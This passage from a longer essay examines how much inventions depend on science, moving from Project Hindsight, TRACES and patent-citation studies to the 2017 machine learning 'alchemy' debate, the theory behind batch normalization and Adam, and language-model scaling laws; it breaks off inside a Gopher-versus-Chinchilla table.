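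The range in which Preece's formula works is clear only from Heaviside's equations, which reduce to Thomson's when inductance and leakage are small enough to ignore. Undersea telegraphs eventually left that range too, when engineers wanted to send signals much faster and wrapped the copper in permalloy, a magnetic alloy that adds inductance. According to the Naval Marine Archive, the first permalloy cable in service ran from New York to the Azores.

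## How often inventions depend on science: studies of many technologies

Single cases can support either side of the argument. People who think inventors can manage without a theory can cite the steam engine, and people who think foundational research is useful can cite quantum cryptography. Since the 1960s, researchers have therefore examined many inventions and counted how often they depended on science. The first two large studies reached nearly opposite results, mainly because one traced the inventions' origins further back than the other.

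### Project Hindsight

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and in the mid-1960s its research managers wanted to know what the money had bought. They sent teams of scientists and engineers to examine 20 weapon systems and other pieces of equipment, including the Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two naval mines and a transport aircraft. Raymond Isenson, the Army colonel who directed the work, describes it in the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969). Each team compared a system with its predecessor, listed the new ideas, and traced them back through documents and interviews. The teams counted "events", short periods of work in which someone had an idea and first showed that it was feasible.

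The teams documented 710 events and classed 91% of them as technology and 9% as science. In 98% of the science events, the researcher was trying to solve a known practical problem, so only one or two of the 710 events came from curiosity alone. Fewer than 16% of the technology events traced back to science done after 1935.

Better weapons came from combining many small advances. The new howitzer needed only five to seven, but the step from the first Minuteman missile to the second needed about 50. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's summary in *Science*, reports that only 10% of the innovations in the new systems already existed when engineers designed the old ones.

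Isenson also found that explanations usually came after the technique. Recent science had given engineers a fundamentally different way to do something in only two cases: the transistor and other solid-state devices, and a type of battery activated by heat. More often, engineers were already using a technique with some success without knowing in detail why it worked, and scientists then did what he called a "mop-up". Radar engineers, for example, had trouble extracting information from noisy signals. This prompted mathematical research on filters, which led to much better radars. Noisy torpedo propellers prompted research on cavitation, the formation of vapour bubbles in fast-moving water, and engineers used the results to design quieter ones. Both groups of engineers had started without the explanation but needed it to improve their designs.

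The low figure for undirected science is much less informative. The teams mostly counted work done after 1945, and went back to 1935 for only some of the science. Isenson reports that undirected research could take 20 years or more to be used in a weapon, while research aimed at a problem took a median of nine years. Much of the undirected science that might have contributed was therefore too old to count. For example, the period covered the transistor but not the band theory behind it, which dates from around 1930.

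Comparing new systems with their predecessors had a similar effect, because it excluded everything that the old and new systems shared. Isenson acknowledged that if the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events.

The teams also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted the same as a better way to weld aluminium. Isenson argued that this was fair within a single weapon, since a transistor would be of little use in a missile's computer without small capacitors and power supplies. But he accepted that an advance used in many systems must be worth more than one used in a single system.

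Missed events were probably a smaller problem. Isenson estimated that an exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many. As a check, two teams independently studied the same torpedo. One found almost 40% more events than the other, but the two sets were very similar in cost and in who had paid for the work. A more serious problem is that the teams studied only successful research, so they had no failures for comparison.

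Isenson warned that nobody could draw valid conclusions from these data about the long-term value of undirected research. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* in 1966 that the first version had called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small", and that the wording changed after officials at the National Science Foundation and the White House science office expressed concern.

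### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which mainly funds research without a practical aim, commissioned its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in computer memories), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a method of studying short-lived molecules by trapping them in frozen gas). The investigators charted the key events behind each innovation and classed about 70% of them as "nonmission" research, meaning that the researchers had no practical application in mind. These nonmission events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

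| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 military systems | 5 innovations, mostly civilian |
| What the investigators traced | Improvements over a predecessor | The whole innovation |
| How far back they looked | Mostly to 1945, for some science to 1935 | As far as the 1850s |
| Share of events from research without a practical aim | Less than 1% | About 70% |

The two methods could give these answers even for the same invention. Suppose a device completed in 1965 depended on seven undirected discoveries made between 1935 and 1944 and on three engineering advances made after 1955. An investigator who goes back to the 1850s will find that 70% of the events were undirected research, while one who stops at 1945 will find no undirected research. A search limited to the same 20 years would also miss Bell's theorem in the history of quantum cryptography, because Bell published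 it 27 years before Ekert used it to secure a key.

The choice of cases widened the difference. Hindsight's teams studied upgrades, which usually relied on old basic science. Two of the five innovations in TRACES, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for scientific research, so science was likely to have played a large part in them. Five cases are also too few to represent technology in general.

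A longer search has its own weakness, which is that it has no natural end. Anyone who traces an invention's history back far enough will reach people who were studying nature for its own sake. The charts show that these discoveries came first and were relevant, but leave open whether the invention would have failed without them and whether someone with a practical aim would have made the same discoveries a few years later.

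### Citations between patents and papers

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used citations instead of experts' judgements. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), they linked 4.8 million US patents and 32 million scientific papers into one citation network. A patent that cites a paper directly has a distance of 1 from science. If it cites no paper but cites a patent with a distance of 1, its distance is 2, and so on. They measured each paper's distance from patents in the same way. A paper has a distance of 1 if a patent cites it, and 2 if no patent cites it but a paper with a distance of 1 does.

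They found that 61% of patents lead back to at least one paper, and 80% of papers with at least one citation lead forward to a patent. The usual distance was two to four steps. Jones told Kellogg Insight, his business school's publication, that he "would not have thought it was that high". Patents that cite papers directly had more influence on other patents. Papers that patents cite directly had more influence on other papers, which is evidence against the idea that useful research is usually second-rate science.

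A citation route of several steps is weak evidence that an invention needed the science at the other end. If every document cites ten others, with no overlap, the fourth step alone reaches 10,000 documents, many of which will have little to do with the first. Perhaps more surprisingly, 39% of patents had no route to any paper.

Even a direct citation may not mean that the inventor used the source. Applicants must disclose earlier work that affects whether their invention counts as new, and patent examiners add more citations. Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman found in 2006 that examiners had inserted two-thirds of the citations on the average US patent. Inventors also mention papers in the body of a patent, where they explain the invention. Kevin Bryan, Yasin Ozcan and Bhaven Sampat reported in 2020 that only 31% of these papers also appear in the front-page list, which most researchers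 count, and that only 24% of the papers on the front page appear in the body.

Inventors also use other knowledge without citing it. An engineer who designs an antenna has no reason to cite Maxwell, whose equations are in standard textbooks. Some inventors keep their work secret or don't apply for a patent. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018), which uses patents to measure technology, acknowledges this limitation.

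We also can't tell from citations what would have happened without the research. In 2019, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues addressed this using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The agency's rules for ranking applications sometimes give one research area more money than another for reasons unrelated to its promise. By comparing such areas, they estimated that an extra $10 million of NIH funding leads to 2.7 more patents by private companies. This is better evidence that research causes invention than any citation count. But it comes from medicine, where patents matter unusually much, and a lot of NIH research is aimed at particular diseases.

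Artificial intelligence is hard to measure in these ways. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Technology Trends 2019* counted eight scientific papers on AI for every patented AI invention in 2010 and three in 2016, and interpreted the fall as a move from research to products. But companies often adopt AI methods straight from papers and published code. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind most chatbots, in a 2017 paper, and much of its later use by other developers was never recorded in patents. Even when a patent does cite a machine learning paper, the inventor has relied on researchers' work but not necessarily on any understanding of the method, because many such papers describe a method and report that it scored well on tests without explaining why.

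### When trial and error fails

An average over all inventions may also hide large differences between them. In *Science as a Map in Technological Search* (2004), Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson asked which inventors benefit most from science. They treated invention as a search for good combinations of parts, and argued that the difficulty of the search depends on how strongly the parts affect one another.

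A device might have 20 parts, each available in two versions. If each part contributes separately to the result, an inventor can build one prototype, swap one part at a time and keep whatever helps. This takes 21 trials. If the best version of each part depends on all the others, the inventor learns little from one swap about the next, and the only sure way to find the best combination is to try all 2²⁰, more than a million. A theory can help in the second case by ruling out most combinations in advance. It can also give the inventor a reason to continue after several failures.

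Fleming and Sorenson estimated this interaction, which they called coupling, from patent records. The US patent office sorted inventions into more than 100,000 narrow subclasses, and most patents belonged to several. For each subclass they calculated

ease of combination = number of other subclasses that earlier patents combined with it / number of earlier patents in it

A subclass with 100 earlier patents has an ease of 0.8 if it appeared alongside 80 other subclasses, and 0.1 if it appeared alongside only 10. A patent's coupling is the number of its subclasses divided by the sum of their eases. A patent with two subclasses has a coupling of 2/1.6, or 1.25, if each has an ease of 0.8, and 2/0.2, or 10, if each has an ease of 0.1.

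They applied this to about 17,000 patents from May and June 1990 and measured each one's success by how many later patents cited it. Patents that referred to scientific papers did better than others mainly when their coupling was high, and these references made little difference when the parts were easy to combine.

The measure is indirect. Inventors may have avoided combining two kinds of component because nobody wanted the product, not because the parts interacted badly. Companies that read scientific papers may also have better engineers. Still, the result fits the transistor, whose inventors needed the idea of surface states to guide their trials. It also gives a reason to want a theory of training neural networks, since the best value of one hyperparameter often depends on the others. But developers can run thousands of trials on small networks with little compute, so searching without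 a theory is more feasible than it would be with missiles.

### Techniques that work for unknown reasons

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, gives a broader account of why understanding matters. He distinguishes knowledge of how to do something from knowledge about nature, which includes craftsmen's observations as well as formal science. He calls the knowledge about nature that supports a technique its *epistemic base*. When this base is narrowest, people know only that the technique works. Mokyr argues that such techniques are hard to improve, adapt to new uses or repair when they go wrong, so progress tends to slow after the first success. He thinks this is why inventions before about 1800 did not lead to lasting economic growth, and why growth continued once the base widened.

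Canned food is among his clearest examples. In 1810 Nicolas Appert, a French confectioner, published a method of preserving food by sealing it in glass bottles and heating them in boiling water. The food kept for months or years, but nobody knew why. The chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac thought the method worked by keeping out oxygen. In the 1860s Louis Pasteur showed that microbes cause food to spoil, but canners still did not know how much heat was needed to kill the microbes.

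The Royal Navy discovered the danger in 1852, when its inspectors opened cans from the contractor Stephen Goldner and found large quantities of rotten meat. Goldner had started to supply bigger cans, and the middle of the meat had probably never become hot enough. Heat spreading through solid food follows the same equation as a signal in Thomson's telegraph cable, so a can twice as big in every dimension takes about four times as long to heat through. A canner who believed that the purpose of heating was to drive out air had no reason to expect this.

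In the 1890s Samuel Prescott of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and William Underwood, whose family owned a canning company, investigated why some cans of clams were swelling. They found that the clams contained bacterial spores that survive boiling water, and that ten minutes at 121°C killed them. Canners could then work out a safe heating time for each food and can size.

Canning still improved in the 1860s, when American canners began adding calcium chloride to the water to raise its boiling point, which cut the heating time from several hours to less than one. They wanted to produce more cans per day and did not need to know about spores to do it, so their ignorance did more harm to safety than to output.

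Sugar beet breeding is a stronger counterexample. During the 19th century breeders roughly doubled the plant's sugar content, although biologists did not recognise the importance of Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance until 1900. In the 1850s the French breeder Louis de Vilmorin put beets in salt water to find the densest ones, which contained the most sugar. He then judged each parent plant by the quality of its offspring. Like the Cornish steam engineers, he could measure what he wanted to improve and repeat the test many times.

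Fleming and Sorenson's argument helps to explain why this worked. A beet's sugar content depends on many genes, each of which raises or lowers it slightly, largely regardless of the others. Vilmorin could therefore accumulate small improvements for years without knowing that genes existed.

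## The "alchemy" dispute: training methods that worked before anyone could say why

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that machine learning, their field, had come to rely on methods like Vilmorin's, which give better results although nobody can say why. They had won a prize for a ten-year-old paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and Rahimi used the acceptance speech to say that the field had become alchemy. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that this was insulting and wrong. Two training methods, batch normalization and Adam, are useful for judging who was right, because developers adopted both quickly and researchers spent the next decade working out why they succeed.

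### The exchange

Rahimi meant the comparison partly as praise. Alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and some medicines, as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports, but they thought they could turn base metals into gold. He considered alchemy good enough for photo-sharing services, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*. But developers were now building systems for healthcare and public debate, and he wanted those to be based on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

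Some of Rahimi's evidence showed that training could fail for trivial reasons. In one example, a change in how software rounded numbers ruined a training run. In two others, from the public list of problems with Google's TensorFlow software, the cause was adding the same numbers in a different order. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the last digits. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, but adding the 4s first gives 1,010. Such tiny differences could lead gradient descent to a completely different solution. Rahimi also showed a small two-layer network on which gradient descent never settled at a minimum.

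He and Recht corrected two of these examples the following week in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). The rounding had changed one of Adam's settings from 0.999 to 1, which makes the program divide by zero, so this was an ordinary software bug. A colleague had questioned the small network's *condition number* of 10²⁰. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, this number is the steepest curvature divided by the flattest. When it is large, progress in the flattest direction is slow because the steepest direction limits the learning rate. With a condition number of 10⁵ and a typical safe learning rate, halving the distance to the minimum in the flattest direction takes about 69,000 steps. A value of 10²⁰ is extreme, since ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits. But Recht and Rahimi saw similar behaviour after lowering it to 10⁵, so that example still held.

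In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun answered that engineers have almost always built things before theorists explained them. He listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. (Steam engines did come before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before circulation theory, though their inventors used some existing science.) He thought theory came later because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He compared blaming practitioners for the lack of a theory to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot".

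LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because it had already done harm. Mathematicians can prove that training reaches the best solution when the loss is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, but a neural network's loss is not. According to LeCun, researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favor of methods with guarantees, even though the networks performed well. He compared these researchers to someone who looks under a street light for car keys lost elsewhere. In a later comment quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That’s Not a Bad Thing*, he placed this neglect between 1995 and 2010.

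LeCun was among those whose work the field neglected, so he knew the period well but was not a neutral witness. The demand for guarantees was probably not the only cause of that neglect. Rival methods did about as well as neural networks on many of the small datasets of the 1990s. Networks clearly outperformed them around 2012, when developers had a million labelled photographs and graphics processors fast enough to train on them. Still, the lack of a theoretical guarantee was a poor reason to drop a method, because the guarantees covered only whether training would find the best fit, which networks turned out not to need.

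Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* accepts LeCun's point for anyone with a practical goal, but argues that someone who wants to understand an unfamiliar subject can sensibly start with the parts that are easiest to study.

### What Rahimi wanted

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi denied that he was asking for more mathematics: "Math for math's sake won't help." He described the problem as one of teaching. Experts like LeCun had developed good intuitions through years of experiments, he argued, but newcomers could not learn them because researchers discussed whole models instead of small parts. He asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let other people work as productively as the experts. In the addendum, he and Recht wrote that they wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention". By rigour they mainly meant controlled experiments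 like those physicists do, instead of trying things until one beats a benchmark.

This narrowed the dispute. LeCun agreed about teaching but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist. He pointed out that nobody has a general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity or for the flow of a viscous fluid.

Some simple theorems do exist. Mark Schmidt of the University of British Columbia presented one in a 2026 ICML tutorial, *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* It sets the same limit on the learning rate as in the one-weight example, 2/L, where L is now the steepest curvature of the loss. Schmidt compared 25 steps at the safe rate of 1/L with 24 steps at 2.1/L followed by one at 1/L, and the second run ended closer to the minimum. In the steepest direction, each oversized step multiplies the distance from the minimum by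 −1.1, so after 24 steps the weight is almost ten times as far away as at the start, but the final step removes that whole distance. In a direction with a hundredth of the curvature, the distance falls to 59% of its starting value, compared with 78% in the safe run. Developers often keep the learning rate high for most of training and lower it at the end, and this calculation shows why that might help.

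The blog post *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) takes a position between the two men. It accepts methods that have no theory, but not careless tests of them. Developers often adjust a method for months, run many versions and publish the best result, which is weak evidence that the method works for the reason they give. The post's author had found a theoretical flaw in scheduled sampling, a way of training networks to produce text, and people replied that the method must be correct because it had won a benchmark competition.

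The argument was still going in 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a keynote talk, *Is this really science?*, offering what his subtitle calls "a lukewarm defense of alchemy" (Kolter, 2024). He spoke at a workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks, the kind of work Rahimi had asked for.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization was one of Rahimi's main examples of a method that nobody understood. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it at Google. Developers train a network on small groups of examples called *mini-batches*. Each unit in a layer produces one number, x, for each example. Batch normalization takes the mean μ and the variance σ² of these numbers over the mini-batch and calculates

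x̂ = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) and y = γx̂ + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The unit passes on y. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its weights, so it can undo the normalization if that lowers the loss. Suppose a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5 and the variance is also 5, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. After training, the network uses fixed averages instead, so that its answer for one example does not depend on the others.

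Ioffe and Szegedy wanted to solve a problem they called *internal covariate shift*. Every training step changes the early layers, which changes the inputs of the later ones, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. Some networks of the time used the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which has a slope of 0.25 at x = 0 but only 0.0066 at x = 5. If the inputs of such a unit drift from 0 to 5, its gradient becomes almost 40 times smaller and it nearly stops learning. Keeping the mean and variance of the inputs fixed should prevent this.

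They did understand part of the mechanism well. In early trials they had calculated the normalization separately from the gradient, and the weights grew without limit. Gradient descent would add a constant to a unit's output and the normalization would then subtract it, so the loss never fell and the constant kept growing. They fixed this by including the normalization in the gradient calculation.

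Batch normalization let a leading image classifier reach the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a viewer's notes on a talk by Ioffe, reports that training this kind of network had taken Google a month. Batch normalization cut that to 15 days, and then to three days once developers used the higher learning rate it allowed.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* with the kind of simple experiment Rahimi had asked for. They trained an image network without batch normalization, with it, and with it followed by random noise. The mean and variance of the noise changed at every step, which brought back the shifting inputs that batch normalization was supposed to remove. The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than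 the plain one, although its layers' inputs were less stable than the plain network's.

A supporter of the original explanation could object that the mean and variance are the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues tried a second definition of the shift. They calculated a layer's gradient, updated all the earlier layers, and recalculated it. If the update had shifted the layer's inputs in a way that mattered for learning, the two gradients would differ. Batch normalization often made this difference larger. In one 25-layer network, the two gradients barely differed without batch normalization and were almost unrelated with it, yet the network trained far better with it.

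Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss *smoother*: its slope changes less from one place to the next. They followed the gradient from points along a training run and measured how quickly it changed. Early in training, the change was nearly 100 times smaller with batch normalization. Training can use a higher learning rate when the slope changes more slowly, so this accounts for the higher rates that batch normalization allows. It also fits Ioffe's finding that raising the learning rate made training five times faster.

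*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) places more emphasis on how the method separates the length of a unit's list of weights from its direction. In the example above, doubling all the weights would give 4, 8, 12 and 16, which have the same normalized values as before. Only the direction of the weights affects the output, so the gradient is at right angles to them, and by Pythagoras's theorem every step makes them longer. If the weights have length 1 and an oversized step moves them sideways by 3, their new length is √10, or about 3.2. Longer weights have smaller gradients and also turn less for a step of a given size, so the next step will turn them only about a tenth as far, which partly corrects for a learning rate that is too high.

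Neither account is complete. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a third account, in which batch normalization makes the signal in networks with layer-skipping shortcuts mostly follow those shortcuts at the start of training. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (Dannemann and Junike, 2025) gives a counterexample to one of Santurkar and colleagues' theoretical claims, which concerns the starting weights, but this does not affect their experiments. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) still calls the theoretical explanations "limited" and adds one of its own. Researchers therefore broadly agree about what batch normalization makes possible and have good evidence against the first explanation, but they have not agreed on a replacement.

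The wrong explanation did little visible harm. Developers needed to know how to calculate the normalization and that they could raise the learning rate, and both were in the 2015 paper. But the explanation did mislead readers. The paper had more than 6,000 citations by 2018, and most people who used the method accepted its explanation. The test that undermined it needed only a standard network and a small public set of images, so someone could have run it in 2015.

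### Adam and its faulty proof

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in December 2014, is a replacement for plain gradient descent. For every weight w it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new w = old w − η × m/√v

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. (The full rule also corrects both averages for starting at zero and adds a tiny constant to √v.) If one weight has a steady gradient of 10 and another a steady gradient of 0.001, gradient descent moves the first 10,000 times as far as the second. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so it moves both by η.

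Kingma and Ba included a proof that Adam works on convex problems. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found that the proof was wrong, and gave an example in which Adam moves to the worst possible answer. A version of it has one weight between −1 and 1 and gradients that repeat in the order 3, −1, −1. They add up to 1, so the loss rises with w on average and the best value is −1. Let β₁ be 0 and β₂ be 0.1. Once the averages have settled, the three steps are as follows, in units of the learning rate:

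| Gradient | Gradient descent | Adam | AMSGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | +1 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −1 | +1 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Total | −1 | +0.68 | −0.35 |

The large gradient immediately raises v, which shrinks that gradient's step, but v has mostly fallen back by the time the small gradients arrive. The steps from the two small gradients together outweigh the step from the large one, so Adam pushes w towards +1. Reddi and his colleagues corrected this with AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. That number can never fall, so the steps stay in proportion to the gradients.

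Practitioners gained little from AMSGrad. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, v changes so slowly that it stays close to 3.67 in this example, and Adam moves in the right direction. Reddi and his colleagues proved that a bad example also exists for the usual settings, but the error becomes large only if the big gradients are hundreds or thousands of steps apart. *Adam, Gradient Descent and Zipf's law* (Kunstner, 2026) lists AMSGrad as one of 84 optimizers to show how crowded the field is.

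Later theorists explained how Adam could succeed despite the counterexample. Reddi and his colleagues had chosen the settings first and then constructed a problem on which Adam fails with them. In 2022 Yushun Zhang and colleagues started with a given problem and proved that unmodified Adam gets close to a point where the gradient is zero if β₂ is near enough to 1, even if the loss is not convex. Developers had already settled on a β₂ near 1 by trial and error.

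These proofs show that Adam works but not why it does better than gradient descent. Its advantage is small on many tasks, but in Kunstner's results it trained language models about ten times faster. The gap remained when Kunstner and his colleagues used the whole dataset at every step, which counts against the popular explanation that Adam better handles the noise in gradients from small mini-batches. They also found that Adam behaved much like *sign descent*, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, regardless of the size of its gradient.

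They traced the advantage to rare words. By Zipf's law, the k-th most common word in a language occurs roughly 1/k times as often as the most common one. In a simple model with a separate weight for each word, gradient descent moves a weight in proportion to how often the word occurs, so it learns the 10,000th word 10,000 times more slowly than the first. Sign descent moves both words' weights by the same amount. For a model that predicts each word only from the one before, Kunstner and his colleagues proved that the number of steps needed grows in proportion to vocabulary size with gradient descent, but only in proportion to its square root with sign descent. With 10,000 words, that makes sign descent about 100 times faster. They got this result by starting with a case that was easy to study, running a simple experiment and then proving a simple theorem.

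The imbalance between common and rare words may not fully explain Adam's advantage over gradient descent. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe an experiment in which researchers kept gradient descent's direction for each layer but took the step length from Adam. This trained transformers as well as Adam did. A single step length per layer can't correct an imbalance between words inside that layer, so this result is hard to reconcile with the word-imbalance explanation.

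Adam's history also includes a small example of the harm LeCun complained about. AdamW, which changes how Adam keeps weights from growing too large, became the standard choice for language models. Conferences rejected the AdamW paper three times, according to the ICML tutorial. The final review said that earlier versions had "suffered from a lack of theoretical justification", and that the conference was accepting the paper because so many other groups had confirmed the improvement.

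### Both methods in 2025 and 2026

Both papers won awards in 2025 for their influence over ten years. ICML, another large machine learning conference, honoured Ioffe and Szegedy. ICLR (2025) honoured Kingma and Ba, calling Adam the default optimizer for countless leading models. Batch normalization is still standard in convolutional networks, which mostly process images, according to IEEE's *Batch normalization*. Transformers usually use a related method called *layer normalization*, which averages over the units of a layer for one piece of the input at a time, instead of over a mini-batch.

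Developers can now train transformers without normalization. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, noticed that the outputs of layer normalization, plotted against its inputs, often form an S-shaped curve. They replaced layer normalization with tanh(αx), a function with the same shape, in which α is learned. It keeps small values nearly in proportion and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1, without calculating any averages. Their transformers did as well as normalized ones or better, mostly with no extra tuning. In December 2025, *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* reported that a similar curve, based on the error function from statistics, does better than normalization. Networks with this curve fit their training data less closely but performed better on new data.

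A theory that attributes the benefit to controlling averages and variances therefore can't be right for transformers in general. These experiments are weaker evidence about batch normalization in image networks, where the averages are taken across different examples. They also show how much a simple observation can achieve. Developers had used such layers for years, believing they were essential, and Zhu and colleagues started by plotting what the layer did.

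Adam has been harder to replace. Schmidt's tutorial describes most attempts to improve on it as failures. A 2020 benchmark found that newer optimizers did not consistently beat it. In a 2024 competition for methods that need no manual tuning, only one entry beat AdamW, and it was a version of AdamW with different step sizes. Recht and Rahimi's addendum suggests one reason. Developers adjust a network's design until Adam or gradient descent can train it, so the designs they keep suit those methods, and a better optimizer may do worse on them.

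The most successful challenger is Muon, which Keller Jordan and others developed in 2024. Schmidt says it came from volunteers who compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and from discussion on Twitter, without a proof. A layer's weights form a grid of numbers, or matrix, and so does the running average of their gradients. Mathematicians can write any such matrix as

G = UΣVᵀ

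where U and V contain directions at right angles to one another and Σ contains the strength of the gradient along each. Muon replaces every strength with 1 and moves the weights by −η × UVᵀ. If the gradient is 100 times stronger along one direction than another, Muon moves equally far along both. Adam evens out the steps for single weights, whereas Muon does so for patterns that involve many weights at once.

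In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, so the method works on models far larger than the ones volunteers developed it on. But its advantage is uncertain. A 2025 comparison that Schmidt cites found that new optimizers save less time than their inventors claim, and that the saving shrinks as models grow. The developers of another 2025 model tried newer methods and went back to AdamW. Muon also came into use before anyone had explained its success, and Kunstner is now investigating whether uneven data is the reason here as well.

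Schmidt has since quoted Recht as saying, "I'm skeptical that optimization theory helps us do anything". That is consistent with Recht's position in 2017, when he and Rahimi mainly wanted better experiments.

### How this differs from quantum mechanics

Physicists who refused to interpret quantum mechanics could still calculate with it. Schwinger calculated the electron's extra magnetism on paper, and his result matched the measured value. In 2017, a developer who wanted to know whether a network would train with a higher learning rate or ten more layers had no comparable calculation and had to try it. This gap was behind Rahimi's complaint. "Shut up and calculate" is advice for people who have a formalism they can use to make predictions, and deep learning practitioners mostly had habits and examples to copy.

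Machine learning does have exact rules. *thoughts on learning mechanics* points out that deep learning "directly exposes its 'equations of motion'". But getting a prediction from those equations requires carrying out every step, which is the same as training the network. LeCun overlooks this in his comparison with three bodies and viscous fluids. Even without a general formula, astronomers can compute where three planets will be next year long before the planets get there, but working through a network's equations gives no such lead over training it.

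The missing explanations in machine learning and physics also differ in kind. The claim that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift was about cause and effect, and Santurkar and colleagues could test it by putting the shift back. No test can currently decide between the Copenhagen interpretation and many worlds, so Rahimi was asking for something much more attainable than an agreed interpretation of the quantum state.

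The choice of interpretation of quantum mechanics made no difference to the transistor, but a developer who could predict the right learning rate for a large network would save the cost of many trial runs. Simon and colleagues argue that quantitative predictions of this sort are starting to appear, and that researchers can test them and find them wrong.

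## Scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer: what partial theories have given machine learning

Developers plan large training runs using two partial theories. *Scaling laws* are formulas fitted to the results of many smaller runs, not derived from a deeper theory. *Maximal update parametrization* (μP) is a set of rules for choosing hyperparameters, which theorists derived by asking how a network behaves as its layers become infinitely wide. Both reduce the need for expensive trials, but μP's derivation also gives developers a reason to expect its rules to hold at a new size.

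### A law for the loss

A language model predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With a loss of 2, p is typically e⁻², or about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which is another word for weights. They did not count the parameters that encode the vocabulary, because the results formed cleaner lines without them. When the networks had enough data and training time, the loss was close to

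L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is about 8.8 × 10¹³. This is a *power law*, which makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. It gives a loss of 4.02 for a million parameters and 2.38 for a billion. Every doubling of N lowers the loss by about 5%, so halving it takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Similar laws held for the amount of data and for *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in training. The network's shape mattered little: one with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

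Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. They hoped someone would find a theory that explained these laws, as statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics.

### Dividing a budget between model size and data

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations, so with fixed compute, a model twice as big can train on only half as much data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows with compute C as C^0.73, so D grows as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with 100 times more compute should make the model 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times more data. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

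Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and reached a different answer. They concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, each as about C^0.5, so 100 times more compute calls for a model 10 times larger and 10 times more data. One of their three methods was to fit the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

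Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having limited parameters and limited data.

To test the advice, they trained Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The table shows what the formula gives for the two models. The formula's constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which corrected the original fit: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

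| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss that always remains | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
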